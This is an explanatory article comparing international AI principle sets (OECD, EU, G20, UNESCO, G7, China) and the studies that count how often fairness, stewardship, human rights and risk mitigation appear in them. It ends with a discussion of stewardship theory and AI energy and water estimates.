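# Stewardship, fairness and risk mitigation as principles for trustworthy AI

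## What AI principle sets are and who issued the main ones

An AI principle set is a document that lists general values or duties meant to guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, governments, international bodies, companies and civil society groups have issued hundreds of them, usually describing their subject as "trustworthy", "responsible" or "ethical" AI. Four demands recur in the most influential sets. Stewardship means taking care of AI and its effects on people and the planet on behalf of others who have a stake in them. Human-rights-respecting design means identifying the rights a system could affect and building in safeguards before and during its use. Fairness means that AI should not treat people or groups unjustly. Risk mitigation means finding possible harms, reducing their likelihood or severity, and checking what remains.

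### Principles, rules, standards and rights

An employer that uses software to rank job applicants might adopt the principle "Be fair" or the rule "Publish selection rates by sex each year." The principle names a value, and two honest managers can disagree about whether they have lived up to it. Compliance with the rule is easy to check. If 200 men and 100 women apply and the company interviews 40 of the men and 10 of the women, an auditor only has to confirm that it published rates of 20% and 10%. The auditor can't tell from those rates whether the gap is unjust, which is what the principle is about, so a company could follow the rule and still treat women badly.

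The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic account of the difference between rules and principles in 1967. For Dworkin, a rule either applies to a case or it doesn't, while a principle has weight, and a judge may have to balance it against principles that support a different decision.

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to do or measure something, usually from a standards body. For the employer, a standard might define who counts as an applicant, which stage of hiring counts as selection, and how to handle people who did not state their sex. Companies can normally ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. A right, by contrast, belongs to a person, so an applicant with a legal right not to suffer discrimination can take her case to a court or tribunal whether or not the employer has endorsed a principle set.

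Different frameworks use these labels differently. Pileggi (2026), in *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, built a machine-readable vocabulary out of two frameworks, Australia's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles and the European Union's ethics guidelines. In that vocabulary, nothing can be both a principle and a fundamental right, but principles and requirements must be allowed to overlap because accountability is a principle in the Australian list and a requirement in the European one.

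Most AI principle sets are soft law, meaning that they state expectations but create no legal obligation and carry no legal penalty. Whether a text is legally binding does not depend on how vague it is. Courts enforce a constitution's equality clause even when it is as vague as "be fair", and a voluntary code can run to pages of detail without giving anyone grounds to sue.

### The first wave, 2017 to 2019

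Private groups and companies published AI principles early. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published 23 principles that grew out of a conference at Asilomar in California. Google published its own in June 2018, after employees had protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. By contrast, only a few governments had a national AI strategy in 2017, according to a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024).

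The European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group received more than 500 comments on the first draft of its ethics guidelines and published the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group tried to turn values into questions a project team could answer, using three layers. The first contains four ethical principles derived from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The second contains seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, non-discrimination and accountability. The third is a list of assessment questions, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines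 for Trustworthy AI* describes as aimed mainly at developers and deployers.

The guidelines had no legal force. FERMA, the federation of European risk managers' associations, welcomed them and said they could shape future EU legislation. This proved right when the EU later passed its AI Act.

### The OECD Recommendation

Six weeks after the European guidelines came out, on 22 May 2019, ministers at the OECD adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was the first set of AI principles that governments had agreed among themselves. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities had met four times over the preceding winter to scope it. The heading of its first half is "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and there are five of them, given here in their current form:

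- **1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Stakeholders should steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as smaller inequalities and healthier natural environments.
- **1.2 The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and put safeguards in place, for instance human oversight.
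- **1.3 Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it affects badly should get enough information to challenge the output.
- **1.4 Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. People should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm.
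- **1.5 Accountability.** AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems. They should keep records that allow others to trace datasets and decisions, and manage risk in every phase.

Only the first principle puts its duty on "stakeholders", a much wider group than "AI actors". An AI actor is anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including an organisation that only deploys a system somebody else built. Stakeholders include everyone a system affects, even indirectly, so the first principle, read literally, makes a person whose loan application an algorithm rejected one of the stewards.

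The Recommendation uses qualifiers throughout, such as "appropriate to the context", "consistent with the state of the art" and "based on their roles". These are hard to avoid in a document that has to cover both spam filters and medical diagnosis systems, but they also mean that an outsider can rarely show that a particular act breaches the Recommendation.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments, which aim to promote AI at least as much as to restrain it. Governments should invest in research and open datasets. They should foster access to data, computing power and connectivity. They should give developers controlled environments in which to test systems before scaling them up. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and co-operate across borders, including on technical standards and comparable measures of progress.

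#### The 2023 and 2024 revisions

OECD governments have revised the text twice. In November 2023 they changed only the definition of an AI system, which is now a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Adding the word "content" extended the definition to generative AI, meaning systems that write text or make images. The new definition also covers systems whose objectives nobody has stated explicitly and systems that keep changing after deployment.

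The revision of May 2024 went further, for reasons given in the OECD review. Worries about synthetic media led to new wording on misinformation and disinformation. The passage on overriding or retiring a misbehaving system came out of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The drafters added privacy to the heading of the second principle and explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability in the first. They also changed "bias" to "harmful bias", because the target is bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination.

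The 2024 revision's most important change for risk mitigation was to move the duty to manage risk systematically from safety to accountability, because the duty applies to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life. The 2019 version gave privacy, digital security, safety and bias as examples of risks, and the revision added human rights, labour rights and intellectual property.

One change arguably weakened the requirements. Under the 2019 wording, AI actors should give people harmed by an AI decision plain information on the factors and logic behind it, so that they can challenge it. Since 2024, AI actors should explain the factors and logic only "where feasible and useful". They still have a separate duty to provide information that lets people challenge an output, but the wording doesn't specify what that information must contain. The OECD presents this as a clarification,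 though it may also benefit companies whose models are hard to explain.

#### What adherence commits a government to

OECD Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, and its international agreements bind their parties. Recommendations are "not legally binding" but represent a "political commitment", and the governments behind them are expected to do their best to carry them out. Companies do not sign the Recommendation. Whether AI actors have to comply with it depends on how each adhering state chooses to implement it, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal tracker.

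In *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 update, the OECD defends the non-binding form as a way for governments with different cultures and economies to adapt the principles at a manageable pace. The post also says the drafters avoided the word "ethics" because ethical values vary between cultures and they wanted more specific terms. The OECD's case is fair, and the breadth of membership is some evidence for it. But when the OECD surveyed adherents for the 2024 review, they said their main difficulty was turning such high-level principles into practical measures, and several thought that dealing with the risks would also take regulation.

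In May 2019, the OECD AI Principles had 42 adherent countries, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). These were the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023, there were 38 members, including Colombia and Costa Rica, and eight non-members. With the European Union, that makes 47 adherents, the number still on the OECD's overview page, but it looks out of date. Saudi Arabia's adherence became public in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counted it among ten non-member states. Adding the 38 members gives 48 countries, or 49 adherents with the EU.

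Soft law can still have diplomatic and legislative consequences. A country must adhere to the Recommendation before it can join the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental programme, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The drafters of the EU AI Act and of the Council of Europe's AI convention adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. Project DISCO's *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence* points out that the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

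A binding agreement does not necessarily take effect quickly either. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, was still urging states to ratify it so that it could enter into force.

Adherents had asked for more practical help, which the OECD has been providing. In February 2026 it issued guidance meant to help companies apply the principles (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). The same month, it published the method for an index that tracks how far governments have implemented the principles (OECD, 2026).

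### The G20, China, UNESCO and the G7

Within three weeks of the OECD text's adoption, trade and digital ministers of the G20, the group of major economies, attached its five principles to their joint statement. They met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and used the OECD's 2019 wording. The G20 (2019) ministers described the principles as "non-binding". In the annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles, which apply mainly to developers and users of AI, but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, including the ministers' own.

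Even so, the G20 version extended the principles to countries that had not signed up to the OECD's version. The Japan Times (2019) noted as the meeting opened that two such countries, China and Russia, were taking part.

In June 2019, a national expert committee under China's science ministry published eight governance principles for "responsible AI": harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. A set of ethical norms followed in 2021. In October 2023, the Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that calls for fairness, risk-based testing and respect for national sovereignty. Much of the vocabulary resembles that of OECD and EU texts. However, sovereignty has no counterpart among the OECD's five principles,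 and the Chinese documents refer to respect for people's "rights and interests" rather than to human rights and democratic values, as the OECD text does.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest backing. UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time, adopted it in November 2021. It is much longer than the OECD's text, with four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy action. Human rights and dignity come first among the values. States apply it voluntarily, though UNESCO expects them to report on what they have done and offers to assess how ready they are to apply it.

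The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. That October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct with a narrower focus than the earlier texts, written for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. The code is voluntary, but it is more like a list of tasks than those texts are. Its eleven actions include testing systems before release, watching for misuse afterwards and publishing reports on capabilities and limitations.

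Governments and companies are still issuing new declarations. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a Paris call on AI safety and security with the heads of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

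### The main sets side by side

Numbers in the last four columns are those of the principles, requirements or actions in each text.

| Issuer and text | Date | Legal status | Addressed to | Stewardship | Human rights | Fairness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, Ethics Guidelines | April 2019 | Expert advice, not binding | Those who develop, deploy or use AI | Requirement 6, societal and environmental well-being | Basis of the four ethical principles | Ethical principle; requirement 5 | Prevention of harm; requirement 2 |
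| OECD Recommendation | May 2019; revised 2023, 2024 | Political commitment, not binding | Governments and AI actors | Heading of first half; 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2; harmful bias in 1.5 | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | Annex to a ministerial statement, not binding | As in the OECD text | As in the OECD text | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| China, expert committee's principles | June 2019 | Official guidance, not binding | Developers, users and managers of AI | 1, harmony and friendliness | "Rights and interests" in 1; privacy in 4 | 2 | 5, safety and controllability |
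| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | Not binding; states report on progress | Member states, with guidance for AI actors | Environmental value; sustainability principle | First of four values | Fairness and non-discrimination | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security |
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Voluntary | Developers of advanced AI | 9, global challenges | Introduction | Introduction; bias among the risks in 1 | 1, 2 and 5 |
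| China, Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | Mainly governments | Well-being of humanity | "Rights and interests" | Non-discrimination | Testing by level of risk |

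## How far the principle sets agree

Every text in the table above has an entry under all four demands, but this doesn't establish broad agreement, because an entry only means that a reader found some passage to put there. Researchers who compare hundreds of documents have the same problem. They attach a short label (a "code") to each relevant passage, sort the codes under headings such as "privacy", and count how many documents have at least one passage under each heading. The resulting percentages depend heavily on which documents they collect and how broad they make the headings.

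### The main counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) published the best-known count of the principles in AI guidelines. By April 2019 they had collected 84 documents from web pages that listed AI guidelines, the first 200 results of each of six Google searches, and the references in documents they had already found. One researcher attached 1,180 codes to passages about ethical principles, and two researchers sorted the codes under eleven headings.

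Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in less than half of the documents, with solidarity the least common at 6. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents were beginning to converge on the top five, but also found deep differences over what those principles mean and how to put them into practice.

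Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, read fewer documents and applied a stricter test for counting an issue. He picked 21 guidelines that he considered internationally influential. An issue counted only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness were the most common issues, each counted in 17 guidelines. The count gives every guideline equal weight, although they range in length from Microsoft's 75 words to more than 108,000 from the engineers' association IEEE.

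*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, identified 47 principles in 36 prominent documents and grouped them into eight themes. According to the summary in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and human control of technology in 69%. Fairness probably scored higher than in the 2019 count because the 84 documents in that count included texts on a single subject, such as a Norwegian regulator's report on AI and privacy, where there was less reason to cover everything.

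Corrêa and colleagues assembled 200 documents from 37 countries and grouped their principles under 17 headings. Reliability and safety, which they treated as one principle, appeared in 78% of the documents. They classed 98% as proposing non-binding guidance and 4.5% as proposing binding rules, though a document could do both. Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Just 2% of all 200 offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias in a model.

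A more recent preprint, *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, reports transparency in 82.5% of 200 guidelines, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%. It very likely shares a corpus with *Worldwide AI Ethics*, because the two studies have the same number of documents, the same number of headings and the same figure for reliability. Its results are therefore almost certainly not a second confirmation.

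Overlap between samples is a general problem. For *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues compiled 436 documents from earlier reviews and inventories and checked how much those sources overlapped. The 2019 sample of 84 included 18 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines and more than half of the Fjeld study's documents (20).

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) compared ten reviews of AI principles in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* and found that the seven most frequent principles closely matched the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. Because the reviews share many of their documents, they are much weaker evidence of agreement than ten independent reviews would be. The match is also partly circular, because several of the reviews include the expert group's guidelines in their samples.

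### How wide headings produce agreement

Jobin and colleagues' "justice and fairness" category covers bias, discrimination, equality, inclusion, diversity, accessibility, redress, the ability to challenge a decision, and the distribution of benefits, among others. Suppose a bank's only principle on fairness is a promise to check training data for bias, and a trade union's only principle is that workers can appeal against a machine's decision. Both documents would count towards fairness. With 50 such banks and 50 such unions, fairness would score 100%, although only half of the documents would include data checks and only half would include appeals.

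Documents can name the same principle but define it differently. Corrêa and colleagues compared a policy paper from the Internet Society, in which fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for all, with principles from New Zealand, in which it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A company could meet the New Zealand definition without creating opportunities for anyone. Accountability varies even more. Most documents make developers responsible for their systems, but some extend that responsibility to users, and the software company Sage extended it to the algorithms themselves.

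The wide heading correctly shows how many documents deal with justice in some form, and the 2019 paper includes the full list of codes. But readers would be wrong to take the number as evidence that the documents demand the same thing.

Automated counts of how many AI ethics documents address fairness also depend on the keywords and how they are matched. Gornet and colleagues filtered their 436 documents with the 2019 study's keywords for justice and fairness, which left 78 documents, or 18%. Their own shorter list ("fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias") matched 48%. Words such as "fair" and "fairness" appeared in 72%. Since "fairness" is also on the 2019 list, the first filter must have required more than one match.

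Human coders also miss things. Hagendorff reported that none of the 21 guidelines in his sample discussed existential threats from AI, but the sample included the Asilomar principles, a list of one-sentence items, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Under his rule for very short documents, that item should have counted.

Coding documents for more specific topics reveals differences that broad categories hide. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues coded 112 documents for 25 topics, with bias and fairness as one topic and inequality as another. They scored each topic 0 if absent, 1 if minor and 2 if substantive. Two people coded every document and spent more than 40 hours resolving their disagreements. Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability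 had the highest average scores, much as in earlier studies.

The sectors differed on lower-ranked topics. Documents from public bodies covered 16.6 topics on average, those from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 15.5 and those from companies 12. Governments gave unusual weight to unemployment and economic growth, while NGOs raised accountability and misinformation more often than companies did. More than half of the public documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with one in five company documents.

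Company documents averaged 14 pages, against 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs. When Schiff and colleagues left out the topics that a document did not cover, the sectors discussed the remaining ones in roughly equal depth, so companies do not necessarily take ethics less seriously.

### Government strategies and international texts

Newer studies often use topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and researchers name the groups. Saheb (2024), in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, applied it to 57 policy documents from 24 countries and found 19 topics. One topic combined transparency, trust and accountability. Another was the safety of self-driving cars, which Saheb filed under "principles". The software removes some of the coder's discretion, but a person still decides what each group of words is about, and that decision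 determines what the study appears to have found.

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, combined both methods to analyse 13 documents from international bodies. They coded six by hand, including the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts and the EU AI Act. Of 75 concepts, 18 (24%) appeared in all six. The share is low partly because the texts differ in length and purpose. The Council of Europe's AI convention contained only 30 of the concepts, so all six could share at most 30. But the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, so these two were bound to overlap.

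Golpayegani and colleagues describe the pattern as "same terminology, different values". They also found that the vocabulary of EU documents shifted over time from ethical principles towards compliance, enforcement and risk classification. Accountability, a core principle for the expert group, became less prominent.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on governments. It codes the goals, methods and principles in 74 national AI strategies, which are plans for a country's AI policy as a whole. Ethical use of AI was a principle in 68 of them, but more specific commitments were much less common. Fewer than 35 strategies included respect for human dignity, fewer than 35 included diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 planned public consultations. Human rights were a goal in 23,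 while 59 governments aimed to become a leader in AI.

Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence". Some of the gap may exist because governments that protect human rights through their constitutions see no need to repeat the point in an AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest a similar reason why national security appeared in only 15 strategies, since many states handle it in separate documents.

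### The four demands in the counts

None of the main studies set out to measure stewardship, human-rights-respecting design, fairness and risk mitigation. Their nearest headings are these:

| Study | Fairness | Nearest to stewardship | Nearest to human rights | Nearest to risk mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 68 of 84 | Beneficence, 41; sustainability, 14; solidarity, 6 | Dignity, 13 | Non-maleficence, 60 |
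| Hagendorff | 17 of 21 | Common good, sustainability and well-being, 15 | No heading | Safety and cybersecurity, 15 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 of 36 | Promotion of human values, 69% | Counted separately from the eight themes | Safety and security, 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues, with shares from *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* | 75.5% | Sustainability, 22% | Dignity and human rights share a heading | Reliability and safety, 78% |

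Fairness is the only one of the four with a heading in every row, and its figure is above 75% each time. Few issuers of general principle sets leave it out, though they may mean different things by it.

Stewardship has no heading of its own. Its content is scattered across other headings, so its apparent level of support depends on how a researcher groups them. Sustainability alone reached 17% in the 2019 count, while Hagendorff's merged heading of common good, sustainability and well-being reached 71%. "Responsibility" in the 2019 study covered accountability, legal liability and acting with integrity. This differs from stewardship because a company can accept liability for a faulty product without taking on any wider duty of care for society or the environment.

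Hagendorff thought care was largely missing from the guidelines. He argued that they treat AI systems as isolated objects for experts to improve, and rarely discuss welfare, nurture or ecological networks. He linked this to the small share of women among the named authors (37%). His evidence for that link is little more than the contrast between reports from the women-led AI Now Institute and the rest of a small sample.

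The counts probably understate how often human rights come up. The 2019 study has no code for human rights, only a dignity heading with 13 documents, though it notes that issuers often connected the two. Yet "human rights" is one of the most frequent phrases in Gornet and colleagues' collection. EU documents usually use "fundamental rights" instead, which a keyword search for "human rights" would miss.

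Fjeld and colleagues found references to human rights in 88% of company documents but only 46% of government ones. The samples were small (eight companies and thirteen governments), and Corrêa and colleagues point out that companies cannot turn such statements into anything more than recommendations. Referring to human rights also falls well short of using a design process that protects them.

Principle sets mostly treat risk mitigation as a way to achieve other aims. Jobin and colleagues found it under non-maleficence, where issuers who accepted that some harm might be unavoidable asked for risks to be assessed, reduced and mitigated. Jobin and colleagues placed liability for any resulting damage partly under responsibility. Support for safety is therefore a poor measure of support for risk mitigation, because a document can call for safe AI without asking anyone to look for hazards. Risk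 is far more prominent in later, binding texts, and Golpayegani and colleagues found that it is one of the main concepts in the AI Act.

### Why the lists look alike

The most charitable explanation for the agreement is that people who think about AI share certain values. A 2018 review by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, which Papademas and colleagues include among their ten, condensed 47 principles from six documents into five principles. Four of these were already standard in medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The overlap also extends across political systems. Hagendorff found privacy, accountability and fairness in both the Beijing AI Principles and the OECD's.

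This explanation fits less well with how quickly the ranking changed. Among the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, fairness, reliability and dignity ranked highest in 2014, accountability in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The ranking of basic moral commitments doesn't usually change that fast, although the figures for the earliest years probably come from few documents.

Copying explains some of the overlap. The G20's adoption of the OECD principles is the clearest case, and Schiff and colleagues noticed governments citing frameworks that NGOs had written. Some organisations also appear more than once in a sample. Five of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed come from AI Now and the IEEE. When ten bodies adopt one committee's wording, they add ten to the count of agreements. Their adoption shows that they all found the wording acceptable, but it is weaker evidence than if each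 had arrived at it separately.

It's hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from copying. In Africa, national strategies match the African Union's continental strategy more closely than EU members' strategies match the EU's. But Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments can reach similar policies independently because they face the same problem at the same time.

Vague wording also lets rivals sign the same text. The Fjeld study counted documents from both China and India as covering privacy. According to Corrêa and colleagues, a Chinese white paper of 2018 presented AI as a way to obtain information beyond what people had consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper wanted the public to understand data collection well enough to give real consent. These policies are close to opposite. If vagueness explains much of the agreement, agreement should shrink as the wording becomes more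 specific. The fall from 68 strategies with ethical use as a goal to 23 with human rights as a goal fits this. Of the explanations here, this one has the best support.

Hagendorff offered another explanation, that the most popular principles are the ones engineers can act on. Companies can buy or build tools to measure bias, protect privacy or explain a model's output, but no software can provide solidarity. This fits Jobin and colleagues' finding that companies referred to discrimination, a term with legal overtones, much less than to fairness and bias. But bias and fairness also rank high among NGOs, most of which have no AI product to fix, so convenience for engineers can't be the full explanation.

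### Whose documents the studies count

The 2019 sample of 84 documents included 34 from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none from individual African or South American countries. The collection of 200 was hardly more balanced. It had 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China and one from India, while South America, Africa and Oceania together accounted for less than 4.5%. Corrêa and colleagues did not think this meant a lack of interest. They pointed to African data protection laws and academic work on AI ethics, which a search for published guidelines would not find.

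Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, looked for documents from every inhabited continent, but 167 of their 521 principle keywords came from the United States and only 20 came from South Africa, Chile and Colombia combined.

Language narrows the samples further. The 2019 study covered documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Faveri and Bhasin identified 95 countries with an AI strategy but left out strategies that were not in English. Translations only partly solve this problem. Gornet and colleagues excluded unofficial ones because a translator's assumptions can slip into the text, and gave as an example the Chinese term usually translated as "harmony". That word appears in the first of the eight principles that China's expert committee published in 2019.

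Samples also become outdated. Nearly two thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, before generative AI became widely known, so the most quoted percentages describe what issuers cared about then.

Adding documents from neglected regions would not necessarily lower the scores. Tidjon and Khomh include recommendations from the think tank Research ICT Africa that Africans define their own values for AI and that collective as well as individual privacy be protected when data crosses borders. Most Western privacy rules protect individuals, so a community's claim over its data is a substantial departure. A coder would still file it under "privacy", which would raise the score for that principle.

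## Stewardship: care for people, society and the environment

None of the main surveys that count principles across documents has a category for stewardship, so its meaning has to be drawn from individual texts. The most influential wording is principle 1.1 of the OECD Recommendation, which says stakeholders should "proactively engage in responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" to pursue good outcomes for people and the planet. Its examples include greater human creativity, the inclusion of underrepresented groups, smaller inequalities and healthier natural environments.

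### What principle 1.1 leaves open

The words "in pursuit of" make this a duty to try, so a company that sincerely sets out to reduce inequality but increases it has still complied. Because the examples follow the words "such as", each steward can choose among them, for instance by promoting creativity while ignoring the environment.

The word "stakeholders" is broad enough to make stewards even of the people a system affects, though other passages partly offset this. AI actors should implement all five principles "according to their respective roles", and principle 1.5 makes them accountable for respecting the other four. But it isn't clear to whom they answer for 1.1. "People and the planet" covers everyone, so no particular person or group can claim to be the intended beneficiary. The text also sets no test for when a steward has failed. Principle 1.3 entitles someone harmed by an AI output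 to information for challenging it, but 1.1 offers nothing similar to a town or a profession that AI has harmed.

The OECD's explanatory page, *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (Principle 1.1)*, narrows the duty a little. Stewards should try to address inequality and the risk that unequal access to technology will widen divides within and between countries. The page leaves the definition of "beneficial outcomes" to public dialogue. This is a reasonable way to get dozens of governments to agree, but companies don't have to wait for that dialogue before building AI systems.

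UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more specific than the OECD text. It says that everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle should reduce its environmental impact, including its carbon footprint, and that governments and companies should assess indirect effects such as mining for raw materials. One aim is to safeguard the interests of future generations. The chapter "Ethical governance and stewardship" mainly addresses states, which should investigate harms and provide redress through "strong enforcement mechanisms". UNESCO therefore treats stewardship largely as a job for governments, rather than as an attitude for everyone to adopt, as the OECD does.

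Under the ninth action of the G7's Hiroshima code, developers should give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change and global health. A developer could do that and still run its data centres wastefully.

### Where the idea comes from

A steward originally ran a household or an estate for its owner. Management scholars adopted the word in a dispute about company executives. Agency theorists assume that managers pursue their own interests, which may differ from those of shareholders, so owners need to monitor and control them. Stewardship theorists think many managers identify with the organisation and want it to do well. Agency theorists therefore want someone other than the chief executive to chair the board and keep watch, for instance, while stewardship theorists see an advantage in undivided leadership. Donaldson and Davis tested the two views in *Stewardship Theory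 or Agency Theory* in 1991 and found no support for agency theory and some for stewardship theory.

In 1997 the same two scholars and David Schoorman argued that either theory can be right, depending on the manager's psychology and on whether the organisation runs on trust or control. In their account, the owner and manager each choose how to act, and the company does best when the owner trusts and the manager acts as a steward. If the owner trusts a selfish manager, the owner loses. If the owner tightly controls a manager who would have been a good steward, the manager becomes frustrated and performs worse. An owner who can't tell which kind of manager he has will therefore find control safer.

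With AI, the public is roughly in the owner's position, except that it did not appoint the developers and can't dismiss them. Principle 1.1 presupposes a relationship of trust that the public did not choose.

Environmental stewardship is different because the steward looks after land, water or wildlife for people not yet born, or for nature itself. These beneficiaries can't check the steward's work. Principle 1.1 covers them too, through its reference to the planet, so someone else has to check on their behalf.

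### A beneficial purpose and a fair spread of gains

"Beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" is too broad to audit as it stands, but it can be divided into narrower duties. The first is to have a beneficial purpose. Before building or buying a system, an organisation can write down what benefit it expects, for whom, and why a simpler method wouldn't be enough. UNESCO wants public authorities to assess openly whether they should use AI at all. Suppose a city expects a chatbot to cut the wait for housing advice from ten days to five. If the wait is still nine days a year later, the project has failed by the city's own measure.

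Outsiders rarely get the information needed for such a comparison. Even investors, who put 61% of all venture capital into AI companies in 2025, struggle to judge these companies against the OECD principles. According to the OECD's October 2026 blog post *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, investors have no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators.

It is even harder to trace who gains and who loses. A call-centre company that replaces 40 of its 100 staff with AI could report what happened to those 40 people and how it divided the savings among customers, remaining staff and shareholders. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO asks companies for such figures. UNESCO wants states to be able to assess AI's effect on poverty, and the OECD asks governments to ensure a fair transition for workers. This is reasonable because a company's own report would leave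 out the jobs that its competitors cut in response. But it also lets a company call itself a good steward without producing any figures on who has lost out.

### Energy and water

Environmental impact is the easiest part of stewardship to measure, and it is getting more political attention. *Tracing the Moving Target* (Deoda and Natani, 2026) analysed EU documents from 2018 to 2025. Its preliminary findings show that the terms "Green AI" and "Sustainable AI" have become more common in recent years, while "Fair AI" appeared only briefly.

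In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) of energy and 0.3 millilitres of water. In August, Google reported 0.24 Wh and 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. These figures are not comparable. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, points out that Altman did not explain his method or which equipment he had counted. The choice of equipment greatly affects the result. Google's own figure falls to 0.10 Wh if it counts only the active AI chips and leaves out idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. Altman also gave an average rather than a median, and a few very long prompts raise an average much more than a median.

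Outside estimates vary far more. Google's researchers list Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a GPT-3.5 prompt, and the online calculator EcoLogits' range of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a short reply. Another estimate is half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 replies, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, which is at least 30 times Altman's figure. Part of the gap reflects real differences, since these estimates cover different models and the water estimate includes water used by power stations.

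Figures per prompt also leave out training. Outsiders can estimate training's footprint if a developer reveals enough, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, does this for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of chip time on chips rated at 700 watts. If the chips drew half of that on average, training used about 976,000 kilowatt-hours, before cooling and other overheads. With overheads, and at 1.8 to 4.0 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, training used roughly 1.9 to 4.3 million litres of water. If the chips had run at full power, they would have used twice the energy. Across the tests on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, changing the assumptions moved the carbon estimates by a factor of three to eight.

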